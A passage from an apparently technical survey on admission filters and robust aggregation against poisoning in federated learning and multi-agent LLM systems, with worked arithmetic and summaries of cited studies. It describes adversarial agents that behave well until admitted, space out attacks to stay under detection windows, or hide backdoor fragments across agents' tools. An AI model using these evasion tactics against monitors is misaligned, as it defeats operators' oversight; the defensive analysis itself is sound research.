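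The argument depends on the cost of entry. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so the phones alone would cost about $6.25 billion, before any spending on modifying them or hiding the operation from security software. Controlling 0.01% would take 100,000 phones, or about $2.5 million.

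They tested these smaller shares on three datasets, using a server that simply averages the updates:

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | With false data from 0.1% of clients | With false updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

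Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. This seems too strong for attacks that send false updates, since one client in 10,000 reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase. The evidence for simple robust rules is stronger, since attacks from up to 1% of clients reduced their accuracy by less than one point in most settings. The tests covered attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, so they do not show how well the rules stop a hidden back door.

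The small shares also rest on the assumption that the service already keeps out Sybil attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its checks on clients before using federated learning.

Later papers challenge this assumption. *MPAF* (2022) presents the first attack designed for fake clients, which have no genuine training data and have access only to the models the server sends them. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, agree that an attacker could not afford to take over a large share of real phones, but argue that the attacker could simulate phones on a laptop. Their first experiment has one fake client for every five genuine ones. At that ratio, the provider of a service with a billion users would have to admit 200 million fake phones.

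Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, object that fake clients may fail the checks that services use to verify devices. They propose malware that makes each infected phone alter its own updates without contacting the others. The attacker avoids the effort and risk of coordinating the phones, but still has to infect enough of them. At the 20% share that they cite from earlier work, the attacker would have to infect 200,000 phones in a system of a million.

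Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, largely agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues. They note that many experiments put a fixed number of attackers in every round, whereas real servers draw clients at random. They calculate that if a server draws 10 of 100 clients, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of the ten. The hypergeometric formula gives 69. But an attacker may not need four clients in every round. An attacker who controls 20 of the 100 would still have at least four in about 11% of rounds, or 55 rounds out of 500.

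Much of this disagreement is about how well services control entry. An operator who verifies devices can reasonably assume a small adversarial share, but if anyone can register, the operator has no basis for assuming any upper limit. The percentages for phone networks are also a poor guide to small groups. In a group of thirteen reviewers, one stolen account gives the attacker a 7.7% share.

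## Choosing an admission filter and setting its threshold

An operator that limits how many places each owner can hold still has to decide which applicants to reject. Filters rely on different signals, and the signal a filter uses determines which adversaries get through.

| Signal | What the filter does | Adversaries likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Checks the agent's identity, owner or deposit | Attackers with real or stolen credentials |
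| Capability tests | Sets tasks with known answers | Able agents that behave well during the test |
| Past conduct | Counts failures and odd behaviour in earlier work | Agents that wait before they attack |
| Distance from other members | Flags contributions unlike the rest | Colluders that stay close to honest members or outnumber them |
| Excessive similarity | Flags contributions that are too alike | A lone attacker, or colluders that vary their contributions |

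Many systems use several signals. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a registry that holds each language-model agent's cryptographic identity, declared skills and deposit. The system then records how well and how quickly each agent works, and the resulting reputation affects which tasks the agent receives. *INFA-Guard* (2026) summarises other designs. One checks identities to prevent impersonation, another looks for unusual patterns of interaction between agents, and a third uses structured interviews to uncover malicious intent.

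Credentials show who runs an agent, but not how it will vote. A capability test can expose an agent that does harm unintentionally. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used five small models to score the answers of larger ones. With no attacker present, one evaluator's scores had a correlation of −0.49 with answer quality, so it tended to prefer worse answers. The paper measured quality by word overlap with a reference answer, which is crude for summaries. A trial on answers of known quality would have revealed the problem before the evaluator joined, but would miss a capable adversary that gives honest scores until the trial ends.

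### Distance and similarity tests flag opposite agents

A distance test flags the member that differs most from the others, while a similarity test flags members that resemble each other too closely. An attacker with many copies can pass a distance test because its copies make each other look normal.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that an attacker may need very few fake clients to corrupt a model. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each of which held images of a single digit. They then added fake clients that held images of 1s labelled as 7s. One fake client made the model misclassify 36% of 1s as 7s. Two raised this to 96%, because only one honest client had correctly labelled 1s.

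The FoolsGold defence adds up each client's updates over time and compares the directions of these totals for every pair of clients. It ignores the size of the totals because an attacker can change it freely, whereas changing the direction weakens the attack. Clients whose totals point in almost the same direction lose most of their influence. FoolsGold held off 990 fake clients when there were only ten honest ones, and the fakes' similarity became easier to detect as their number grew.

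Fung and colleagues also tried Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that removes the most distant updates and averages the rest. When honest clients held very different data and the fake clients sent similar updates, Multi-Krum removed honest clients. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other attackers' updates to match. In one such test, it penalised an honest client that appeared to be colluding with the attacker. Running both methods together stopped a group of five fake clients and a separate lone attacker at once, which neither method did alone.

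Colluders can try to look different. Two fake clients can add random noise to one update and subtract the same noise from the other, which leaves their combined effect unchanged. FoolsGold counters this by comparing only the parts of the model that matter most for its predictions. Fung and colleagues found that attackers could still evade it by sending false updates only when their histories looked different enough. At one setting, the attack required at least ten fake clients for each honest client that opposed them.

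FoolsGold (2018) compares every pair of clients, which limits its use in large groups. Sixty clients form 1,770 pairs, while a million form about 500 billion. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) makes this objection and adapts FoolsGold's approach to networks without a central server.

Similarity is harder to use when agents vote. Honest reviewers should all approve a plainly good change, so their agreement is not a sign of collusion. Shared mistakes are more suspicious, but the studies of correlated errors found that honest language models also share many mistakes. An operator who filtered on similarity alone could exclude honest agents because they run on the same model.

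### How a filter changes the odds and shrinks the group

Whatever signal a filter uses, its detection rate d and false exclusion rate e determine its average effect on the group. A fraction 1 − d of adversarial applicants get in, and a fraction 1 − e of honest ones. The odds that a member is adversarial therefore change as follows:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (1 − d) / (1 − e).

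In the earlier example of twenty would-be reviewers, d = 0.8 and e = 0.2, so the multiplier is one quarter and odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 12. The adversarial share falls whenever d is greater than e.

An admission filter makes the group smaller, and chance has more effect on the makeup of a small group. A filter can therefore reduce the expected share of adversarial agents and still make an adversarial majority more likely.

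To calculate the combined effect, let a = p(1 − d) be the chance that a given applicant is adversarial and gets in, and let h = (1 − p)(1 − e) be the chance that it is honest and gets in. If N applicants are independent and a is less than h, the chance that adversaries match or outnumber honest members is at most

[1 − (√h − √a)²]^N.

This is a Chernoff bound. Let S be the total when each admitted adversary counts as +1, each admitted honest agent as −1 and each rejected applicant as 0. Adversaries match or outnumber honest members when S ≥ 0. In that case x^S is at least 1 for any x > 1, so the probability that S ≥ 0 is at most the expected value of x^S. That expected value is (1 − a − h + ax + h/x)^N, which is smallest when x = √(h/a). Substituting this x gives the formula.

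Suppose 60 agents apply and p is 0.3. The table compares two filters with the same detection rate. The risks are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in tests of real filters.

| Filter | Expected adversarial and honest members | Adversarial share | Upper bound on risk | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 and 42 | 30% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| d = 0.5, e = 0.1 | 9 and 38 | 19% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
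| d = 0.5, e = 0.4 | 9 and 25 | 26% | 1.5% | 0.24% |

The filter in the bottom row halves the number of adversaries and lowers their share from 30% to 26%, but it more than doubles the risk of an adversarial majority. This happens because the filter cuts the honest members' expected lead from 24 to 16, and the random variation in that lead does not shrink as much.

At a detection rate of 50%, the filter stops helping when e reaches about 35%. A filter with a detection rate of 20% breaks even at about 13%, and one with a detection rate of 80% at about 59%. These break-even points do not depend on the number of applicants if the operator judges by the bound. There is also a simple rule for p below one half. The bound always improves if

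e < d × √(p / (1 − p)).

At p = 0.3, e must be less than about 0.65 times d. The limit falls to a third of d at p = 0.1 and a tenth at p = 0.01. The rule is slightly stricter than necessary, but it shows that when adversaries are rare, a filter must reject a much smaller share of honest agents to be worth using.

If the operator instead has a fixed number of seats and enough applicants to fill them, rejections don't shrink the group, so any filter with d greater than e reduces the risk. With 21 seats and p = 0.3, the chance of an adversarial majority is 2.6% without a filter. Even the filter with d = 0.5 and e = 0.4 lowers it to 1.0%, but the operator needs about 37 applicants instead of 21. The replacements must also be no more likely to be adversarial than the original applicants.

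### Why most rejected agents may be honest

Now suppose 1,000 agents apply and only 1% are adversarial. A filter with d = 0.9 and e = 0.05 rejects nine of the ten adversaries and about 50 of the 990 honest agents, so about 85% of the agents it rejects are honest. This is the base-rate problem, in which a filter with a high detection rate and a low error rate can still reject more honest agents than adversaries because adversaries are rare.

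The filter has still reduced the adversarial share from 1% to about 0.1%. Whether that is worth the loss of 50 honest agents depends on the decision rule. The filter is nearly useless for a majority vote, because ten adversaries among 1,000 members can change the outcome only if the honest members are almost evenly split. If the group averages model updates without limiting their size, the filter is too weak, because one adversary can control the result and there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten gets past.

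The same arithmetic applies to an attacker that can reapply after every rejection. Ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of being admitted at least once, so the operator needs to limit how many times each owner can apply, as well as how many places each owner can hold.

Published accuracy figures can hide the base-rate problem. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97, at attack rates of up to 40%, for a detector that reads the internal activity of language models. An F1 score combines the fraction of attackers flagged with the fraction of flags that are correct. A filter with d = 0.9 and e = 0.05 would have an F1 score of 0.91 in a group with 40% adversaries, but only 0.26 in a group with 1%. An operator should therefore look for d and e separately and apply them to the expected adversarial share.

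A second test can let in many of the honest agents that the first test rejects. Suppose the operator retests only the rejected agents, using a different test with the same error rates, and excludes those that fail both. If the tests' errors are independent, this excludes about eight of the ten adversaries and only two or three honest agents. But independence is doubtful, because an honest agent with unusual methods may fail both tests for the same reason.

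### Where to put the threshold

Many filters produce a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the score above which to reject an applicant. A lower cut-off catches more adversaries and excludes more honest agents. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a bell curve, and adversaries' scores follow the same curve shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations. For the 60 applicants at p = 0.3, the bound gives these figures:

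| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the honest average | Honest agents rejected (e) | Adversaries rejected (d) | Upper bound on risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 93% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 16% | 69% | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 50% | 8 |
| 2 | 2% | 31% | 134 |
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 5,350 |

The safest cut-off in the table, 0.5, rejects 31% of honest agents. Raising it to 1 halves that loss and still leaves the bound below one in a million, so most operators would probably prefer it. If p were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a cut-off of 1 would also be the safest in the table. To use this method, the operator needs scores from agents known to be honest and from agents known to be adversarial.

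Without such scores, the operator can compare the members with one another. *SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a group of computers that train a model together. Each computer has a trust score that rises when its updates lie near the centre of the main cluster. The system excludes any computer whose score falls more than a chosen number of standard deviations below the average.

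Colluders can distort this kind of threshold because their low scores pull down the average and widen the spread. If k of n members share one low score and the rest share one high score, the low scores lie √((n − k)/k) standard deviations below the average. In a group of thirteen, that is 3.5 for one colluder, 2.3 for two and 1.8 for three. A threshold of two standard deviations would exclude one or two colluders but would admit all of them if there were three. Measuring from the median would help, since a minority of low scores moves it much less than the average.

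The scoring formula also penalises honest computers in groups with no adversary. In each round, it divides every computer's distance from the centre by the largest distance in the group. The most distant computer therefore scores zero for that round, even if the differences are small. A computer that is always the most distant will gradually lose all its trust.

The experiments give little support for SwarmShield. The main tests used only three computers, one of them malicious. On a standard set of images, the undefended model was right about 59% of the time both without an attack and under each of four attacks, so the attacks did little harm. With SwarmShield, accuracy under attack rose to about 71%, well above the undefended model's accuracy with no attacker. Removing one attacker's influence cannot easily explain a gain that large.

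### Judging agents over many rounds

A single observation may not be enough to tell an adversary from an honest agent. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın et al., 2025) analyses a filter that combines many weak observations. Each agent in the model holds a number and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' numbers. In every round, it also gets a rough trust reading between 0 and 1 for each neighbour. Robots might get this reading from the direction of a wireless signal, which can reveal that several supposed robots are a single transmitter.

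In the simulation, readings ranged from 0.4 to 1 for honest behaviour and from 0 to 0.6 during an attack, so a reading of 0.5 could come from either. But the averages were 0.7 and 0.3, so an agent that attacked in every round fell behind an honest one by about 0.4 per round.

Each agent adds up the readings for each neighbour and trusts every neighbour whose total is within a certain gap of the highest. In the simulation, the allowed gap after T rounds was approximately √(T ln T). The gap grows because honest neighbours' totals drift apart by chance, so a fixed gap would eventually exclude honest agents. If the gap grew too fast, it would never exclude an attacker that strikes only some of the time. √(T ln T) grows faster than the chance differences between honest agents but more slowly than the shortfall in a regular attacker's total.

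An attacker's shortfall depends on how often it attacks. Using the simulation's averages, it can be expected to pass the allowed gap after roughly this many rounds:

| Share of rounds in which the agent attacks | Rounds until its expected shortfall passes the gap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 25% | 650 |
| 10% | 5,400 |

The simulation detected constant attackers around round 20 on average, which matches the top row. An agent that attacks a tenth as often lasts about 300 times as long before detection, so it makes about 30 times as many attacks.

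Akgün and colleagues conclude that if attackers strike often enough, every honest agent eventually stops misclassifying its neighbours. One step of the proof appears to lose a factor of two in an exponent, so the stated error bounds support this conclusion only for a gap about 1.4 times as wide. The narrower gap still worked in the simulation, where both kinds of error were close to zero by round 200. An honest agent also cannot tell when it has made its last mistake.

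The simulation had 30 malicious agents and only 20 honest ones. The filter could cope with this adversarial majority because its evidence came from physical wireless signals, not from the agents' reports. Software agents have no such signals, but an operator could get independent evidence by regularly checking their work against known answers. A filter that only compares agents with each other would have no protection against an adversarial majority.

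Even if the filter eventually classifies every agent correctly, this does not undo the attackers' earlier influence. Suppose three honest agents hold the numbers 1, 2 and 3, so they should agree on the average, 2. An attacker sends 10 in the first round, and everyone averages all four numbers, which gives 4. Even if the honest agents exclude the attacker in the next round, they all hold 4 by then, so averaging again still gives 4.

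In the simulation, the honest agents nearly agreed under every type of attack, but on an incorrect value. The error was generally larger for attackers that took longer to detect. Akgün and colleagues analyse a remedy in which agents observe their neighbours for a while before starting to average. They used a waiting period of 25 rounds in the simulation, and their upper limit on the error shrinks as this period grows.

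A group of code reviewers could have a similar trial period, in which new members vote but the operator does not count their votes. If the operator counts their votes from the start and later excludes an agent, it should recheck the changes that passed with that agent's support.

### Giving suspects less weight

The operator could also admit suspects but give their votes less weight. This can make a filter useful even if it is too inaccurate for exclusion. In the example of 60 applicants, excluding agents using the filter with d = 0.5 and e = 0.4 raised the bound from 0.5% to 1.5%. Because 65% of the rejected agents were honest, their combined votes would still have helped the honest side on balance.

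If honest agents always vote correctly and adversaries always vote together for the wrong answer, the bound on the chance that adversaries hold at least half the voting weight is smallest when each agent's weight is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that it is honest. Those odds are 2.8 to 1 for agents that pass the filter and 1.9 to 1 for those that fail, so an agent that fails should get about 0.6 times the weight of one that passes. The bound is then about 0.4%, which is lower than with no filter and much lower than when agents that fail are excluded.

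With e = 0.1, about 68% of the agents that fail the filter are adversarial. Their votes would do more harm than good, so it is better to exclude them.

Down-weighting works for votes because each vote has a fixed size. When the server takes a plain average of model updates, it also has to limit the size of each update, because a suspect can otherwise make up for its lower weight by sending a larger update.

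The weights also need to be based on reliable evidence. In the evaluator network that Tian and colleagues simulated, each evaluator gained weight when its score was within five points of the group's on a ten-point scale, and lost weight otherwise. Even the least typical evaluator, which tended to give worse answers higher scores, was on average only about two points from the group, so most weights could rise to the maximum.

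As a result, the trust weights had almost no effect. When four of the five evaluators occasionally manipulated their scores, the average payment to the models under evaluation changed by 2.2% with either a plain average or trust weights, and by 0.8% with the median. Tian and colleagues point out that the system judged the evaluators against a group score that their own scores helped to set. They suggest adding occasional tasks with better-established answers to give the weights an independent basis.

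Some systems try to correct a suspect agent instead of isolating it. *When Agents Go Rogue* describes a method that adjusts an agent's internal activity to restore normal reasoning. Groups that used it completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% for groups that isolated suspects, probably because isolating an agent also removes its work. Correction suits honest agents that have fallen for a malicious prompt. It requires access to the model's internals, which the operator may not have if outside companies run the agents.

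### Agents that behave well until they are admitted

An adversary can pass any test of conduct by behaving honestly until it has a vote, and a long record of good behaviour may protect it afterwards. Under the filter that Akgün and colleagues analyse, an agent that attacks from the first round falls outside the allowed gap after about 18 rounds. An agent that behaves well for 1,000 rounds and then attacks constantly can expect to make about 235 attacks before it falls outside the gap, because the gap widens over time.

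Judging only recent conduct reduces this advantage. Suppose the operator suspends an agent when more than half of its actions look abnormal. After 100 normal actions, an attacker could make 100 abnormal ones before its lifetime record reached the limit. If the operator looked only at the last 20 actions, the eleventh abnormal one would trigger a suspension. Kumal and colleagues use a moving window like this and report that their system isolated agents that misbehaved constantly and agents that misbehaved occasionally. However, old offences drop out of a short window, so an agent can stay below the limit indefinitely by spacing out its attacks.

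Screening before admission may miss an attack that shows no signs until later. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry et al., 2026) studies an attack that hides encrypted fragments of a harmful program in several agents' tools and assembles them later. The paper's detector flagged almost no runs before the first fragment appeared. After that, it flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps remaining. It raised false alarms on about 1% of runs without fragments, and on a higher share of runs in which fragments appeared but were never assembled. These rates apply to whole runs, so they don't show how well the detector would identify which agents to remove.

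The operator therefore needs to keep screening members after they join, but repeated tests produce more errors. If a weekly test wrongly flags 1% of honest agents, and its mistakes are independent from week to week, an honest agent has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Excluding agents only after two failures in a row would reduce that to about 0.5%. It would also delay the exclusion of a real adversary by a week, and a detection rate of 90% per test would become 81% for two tests in a row.

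The filter will still wrongly exclude some agents, so they need a way to rejoin. Justine and colleagues give computers with low trust a cooldown period, after which they can rejoin if their behaviour has improved. An adversary can also rejoin by behaving well for long enough, so a returning agent should start with a trial period during which its vote doesn't count.

Monitoring can't stop an agent that attacks only once if one attack is enough to do the damage. For decisions such as approving a change to a password system, the operator has to rely on the voting rule to withstand a few adversaries that have passed every test. An agent also needs retesting whenever its owner changes the underlying model or its instructions, because the earlier results may no longer describe how it behaves.

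## Measuring what is lost when honest but atypical agents are excluded

The false exclusion rate measures how many honest agents a filter rejects, but not how much the group loses by rejecting them. The loss is greatest when those agents know something that the others don't. A robust rule can cause the same loss without rejecting anyone if it ignores an unusual member's contribution in every round.

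### Why rare honest data look like an attack

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model together. For one number in the model, six general hospitals propose +1 and four children's hospitals propose −1. The average is 0.2, but the median is 1, as if the children's hospitals had never joined. If the four were attackers, they could send the same updates, and 1 would be the right answer. A server that receives only the updates cannot distinguish the two cases.

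Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show that robust rules can fail in this way with no attacker present. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using 20 honest clients that held different digits, some much rarer than others. A plain average of the updates reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) 82.6%, and the median 80.4%. According to the paper, such scores mean that the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. When every client held a similar mix of digits, all three robust rules scored above 97%. Letting each client use more data per round did not close the gap, because the differences between clients came from the digits they held and not just from chance.

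Attackers can exploit these differences without sending anything unusual. In Karimireddy and colleagues' "mimic" attack, every colluder copies the updates of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight and the other clients' data too little. With five colluders among 25 clients that held different digits, accuracy was 92.7% with a plain average, which has no defence against attacks, but only 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, which are both robust rules.

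A distance test has no basis for rejecting the copies, because their updates are genuine. A similarity test such as FoolsGold might flag them, but the honest client they copied would look like a sixth colluder.

### How differences between honest members lower the capture threshold

The limits in the earlier table of rules depend on the number of members. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that differences between honest members' data can lower these limits further. They describe the differences with two numbers, G and B, such that at every stage of training

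average squared distance of honest updates from their mean ≤ G² + B² × (length of the mean update)².

G covers the disagreement that remains when the honest members' updates cancel out, as they do at the best joint model. B covers the extra disagreement when the model is far from that point. Earlier analyses usually set B to zero, which assumes disagreement has a fixed limit. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even when two clients fit a straight line. In their example, one client's update grows in proportion to the model's error while the other's is always zero, so the gap between them has no limit.

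With f adversaries among n members, no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²).

The proof describes a group in which one camp of f members does best with the model at one point, another camp of f does best with it at a second point, and the remaining members have only a weak preference. To an observer, either camp could be the adversaries, so any compromise is wrong in at least one of the two cases. If the remaining members' preference is weak enough, the two points can be arbitrarily far apart. B limits how much members' preferences can differ in strength, so a large B allows this with smaller camps.

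| B² | Adversarial share that no method can tolerate | Most adversaries that 13 members can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 |
| 1 | 33% | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 17% | 2 |
| 9 | 9% | 1 |

Below the limit, the smallest error that a method can guarantee is proportional to G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f). With three adversaries (f) among thirteen members (n), the multiplier of G² is 0.43 when B is zero, 0.75 when B² is 1 and 3 when B² is 2, so a group can be within its limit and still have little protection.

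An experiment by Allouah and colleagues supports the general pattern. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine adversaries sent updates with the sign reversed. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, all failed once adversaries made up more than a quarter of the group. The ten honest clients could therefore tolerate three adversaries but not four, although four is well short of a majority. The experiment doesn't show whether a better rule could have tolerated four, because none of the tested combinations is known to reach the theoretical limit.

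Admitting more members helps only if it lowers the adversarial share without raising B too far. An operator could lower B by excluding unusual members. The remaining group would tolerate more adversaries but learn from a narrower range of cases. B is also hard to measure in advance, and Allouah and colleagues had to use a rough method to estimate it even for a simple digit-recognition model.

### Why an average error rate hides the loss

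Suppose 1,000 honest agents apply and 100 of them are atypical. A filter rejects 40% of the atypical agents and 2% of the others.

| | Ordinary agents | Atypical agents | All honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| False exclusion rate | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Admitted | 882 | 60 | 942 |
| Share of admitted honest agents | 93.6% | 6.4% | 100% |

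Only 5.8% of honest agents are wrongly rejected, but atypical agents make up 69% of those rejected, and their share of the honest membership falls from 10% to 6.4%. If the operator screens the members twice more with the same error rates, that share falls to 2.5%.

A filter can reject fewer agents overall and still do more harm. For example, a new filter might reject 1% of ordinary agents and 45% of atypical ones. Its overall rejection rate of 5.4% is lower than the old filter's, but it excludes more of the atypical agents, which are the hardest to replace.

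The effect is greatest in small groups. If an operator picks 13 honest members at random, the chance that none of them is atypical is 25% without the filter and 43% with it. With the filter, the operator would need 21 members to bring the chance back to about 25%. A filter can therefore cancel part of the benefit of a larger group, even if it rejects few agents overall.

The loss from excluding an agent also depends on how the group makes decisions. If only one of thirteen reviewers can recognise a certain kind of back door, a majority vote will overrule that reviewer anyway, so excluding it will rarely change a decision. But if the operator investigates every objection, excluding that reviewer could let the back door through.

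### What robust rules cost small groups of hospitals

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured such losses in groups where each member matters. The study used medical data that already came from separate institutions: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions and skin images from six centres. It compared the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result from a reference point.

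Most rules had two versions, one that counted every institution equally and one that weighted each by its number of patients or images. Every institution and every pair of institutions took a turn as the attacker, which led to 54,214 training runs. All of the groups were too small to use Bulyan, and the four hospitals were also too few to use Krum.

When a large hospital attacks, the group suffers from its false updates but also loses its honest data. Malkani separated these effects by repeating each run without the hospital. The other members processed exactly the same batches of data in both runs, so

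total drop = drop when the hospital is absent + further drop when it attacks.

The table shows both parts, in percentage points, when the largest institution attacks. Negative values are gains. The breast cancer score is based on how often the model correctly ranks two patients by survival.

| Rule | Heart (41% of the data): absence / attack | Breast cancer (29%): absence / attack | Skin (53%): absence / attack |
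|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal weights | 8.2 / 7.2 | 3.8 / 18.8 | 10.6 / 8.5 |
| Median, equal weights | 19.1 / −0.3 | 4.4 / 3.6 | 7.5 / 3.8 |
| Geometric median, equal weights | 15.0 / 1.4 | 6.2 / 6.9 | 7.7 / 3.3 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 19.0 / 1.2 | 3.7 / 8.7 | 10.4 / 2.9 |
| Median, weighted by data | 4.5 / 4.3 | 4.7 / 7.9 | 11.4 / 25.1 |

For heart disease and skin images, most of the drop under the equal-weight robust rules came from the missing data. The rules had stopped most of the attack, although the total drop alone would suggest that they had failed. For breast cancer, the attack did at least as much damage as the missing data under most rules.

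The loss from excluding an agent also depends on how the remaining agents' results are combined. Without Cleveland, the largest heart hospital, a weighted average lost only 1.9 points, while the median lost 19.1. The same records were missing in both cases, so most of the median's loss reflects how it combined the three remaining hospitals.

These two numbers can also help an operator decide whether to exclude a suspect. Let L be the drop when the member is absent, A the further drop when it attacks, and p the chance that this particular member is adversarial. Excluding it costs L if it was honest. If it was adversarial, its honest data are missing either way, so exclusion avoids A at no extra cost. Exclusion is therefore better on average only if

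p > L / (L + A).

The operator should exclude the largest skin centre if p is above 66% under the equal-weight median, or above 31% under the weighted one. For the largest breast cancer region under a plain average, the threshold is 17%. These thresholds apply to average performance under the attacks that Malkani tested. An attacker that plants a hidden back door could do far more harm than A measures.

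#### Which institutions lost influence

With no attacker present, the equal-weight median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave less influence to institutions whose updates were far from the rest. These institutions were not always small, although the heart hospital with the least influence, the Swiss one, had only 30 patients in the training data. Its influence was between 49% and 66% of an equal share.

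Among the skin centres, the largest lost the most influence, while the smallest gained some. The median gave the largest centre 48% of an equal share, and the geometric median gave it 43%. Compared with a plain average, the geometric median raised accuracy on the smallest centre's own images from 76.6% to 91.3% but lowered average performance across all the images from 49.6% to 44.2%.

In the breast cancer data, the region that lost the most influence depended on the aggregation rule. The median gave the South the least influence, and the geometric median gave the West only 40% of an equal share. Krum often selected Canada, which had just 40 patients, and scored 13 points lower than plain averaging. An operator therefore can't predict from size alone which agents will lose influence.

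Clipping reduced performance much less when everyone was honest. It came within 0.2 points of the plain average for breast cancer and skin images, and did 2.5 points better for heart disease. But for breast cancer, keeping unusual members meant that clipping also let through more of the attack than the median did.

Attackers that stay within the normal range can harm individual members in ways that don't show up in the average. One attack moved each number in the update only one standard deviation from the honest average. In the heart group, this attack did the least harm on average, but with median aggregation the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points.

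#### When one hospital decides for everyone

The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median takes the value at which the cumulative weight passes one half, so it always followed this centre, even though the other centres had five of the six votes. The weighted geometric median behaved almost the same way. When every centre was honest, accuracy on the second-largest centre's images was 74.3% under a weighted average but 43.1% under the weighted median. When the largest centre attacked, pooled accuracy fell to around 12%, close to random guessing.

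Weighting after the robust step was safer. A trimmed mean that counts every agent equally when discarding extreme values, and then weights the remaining values, limited the damage from the same attack to 3.0 points.

Malkani also measured what institutions lost on their own patients by staying out. The largest loss was 34.4 points in the heart group, 14.9 in the breast cancer group and 42.0 in the skin group. But an agent can be admitted and still gain almost nothing. Under the weighted median, the five smaller skin centres lost at most 0.7 points by leaving, because the model had barely used their data.

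The study is a single-author preprint and used simple linear models. The skin model used image features extracted by an existing network, which kept absolute accuracy low. The breast cancer test data contained only 32 deaths, so the figures for individual regions are uncertain. The experiments assumed that hospitals report their size truthfully. The comparison between absence and attack is still useful because an operator can repeat it on any group.

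### Does filtering conflict with learning?

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that choosing better rules would not fully solve the problem. Members join a group to learn things they don't already know, so a useful update must be able to change their model in ways they could not have predicted, and an attacker can use the same freedom.

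The argument differs between the two main kinds of filter. A distance test accepts updates close to a reference point. If a member could set the reference point and cut-off to accept every good update and no bad one, it would know enough to search for good updates without the group. Otherwise, some harmful updates lie within the accepted distance, and an attacker can send one in every round until the model reaches the attacker's target.

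A behaviour test tries each update on the member's own data, so members with narrow data are the least able to judge other members' updates, even though they have the most to gain from them. A member whose data represent the whole task can judge updates accurately, but it could also train a good model alone.

In one experiment, Raynal and Troncoso varied how far an update could move each member's model. Two of the 20 participants were adversaries. With a limit of 0.5, neither the honest members nor the attackers made much progress in 50 rounds. With a limit of 5, honest members learned quickly when there was no attack, but attackers gained almost full control when there was one. Setting the limit automatically from the spread of the updates created another weakness, because attackers could nearly triple the limit by increasing the spread.

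Another experiment tested how well members judge updates by how the updates behave. An update counted as harmful if it made the model worse on the full dataset. A member that held a random tenth of the digit images accepted 32% of harmful updates with one test and 37% with another. All the participants were honest, so a deliberate attacker could probably get more harmful updates past the tests.

The paper also shows how an overall score can hide a useless model. Ten participants, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes. Under attack, the error rate was 32%, the same as the best result in the study that had proposed the system. But the attacked model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, so it missed everyone who had the disease.

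The theorem rules out perfect separation of good and bad updates in a group whose members still have something to learn, but it allows a filter that keeps the damage small, as the error bounds of Allouah and colleagues describe. Raynal and Troncoso accept that the remaining risk may be tolerable for a low-stakes task such as predicting which ads people will click.

The argument also relies on the idea that anyone who can recognise a good update can find one, although the search would be inefficient, as acknowledged in the paper. For many AI agent tasks, checking a result is much easier than producing it. A reviewer may be unable to write a program but can run it and see that it gives the right output. The conflict is therefore weaker where the operator can test results directly than where it has to infer honesty from how much an agent differs from the rest.

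### Ways to keep atypical members

The ten hospitals from the first example show how three technical remedies work. Their true average is 0.2 and their median is 1.

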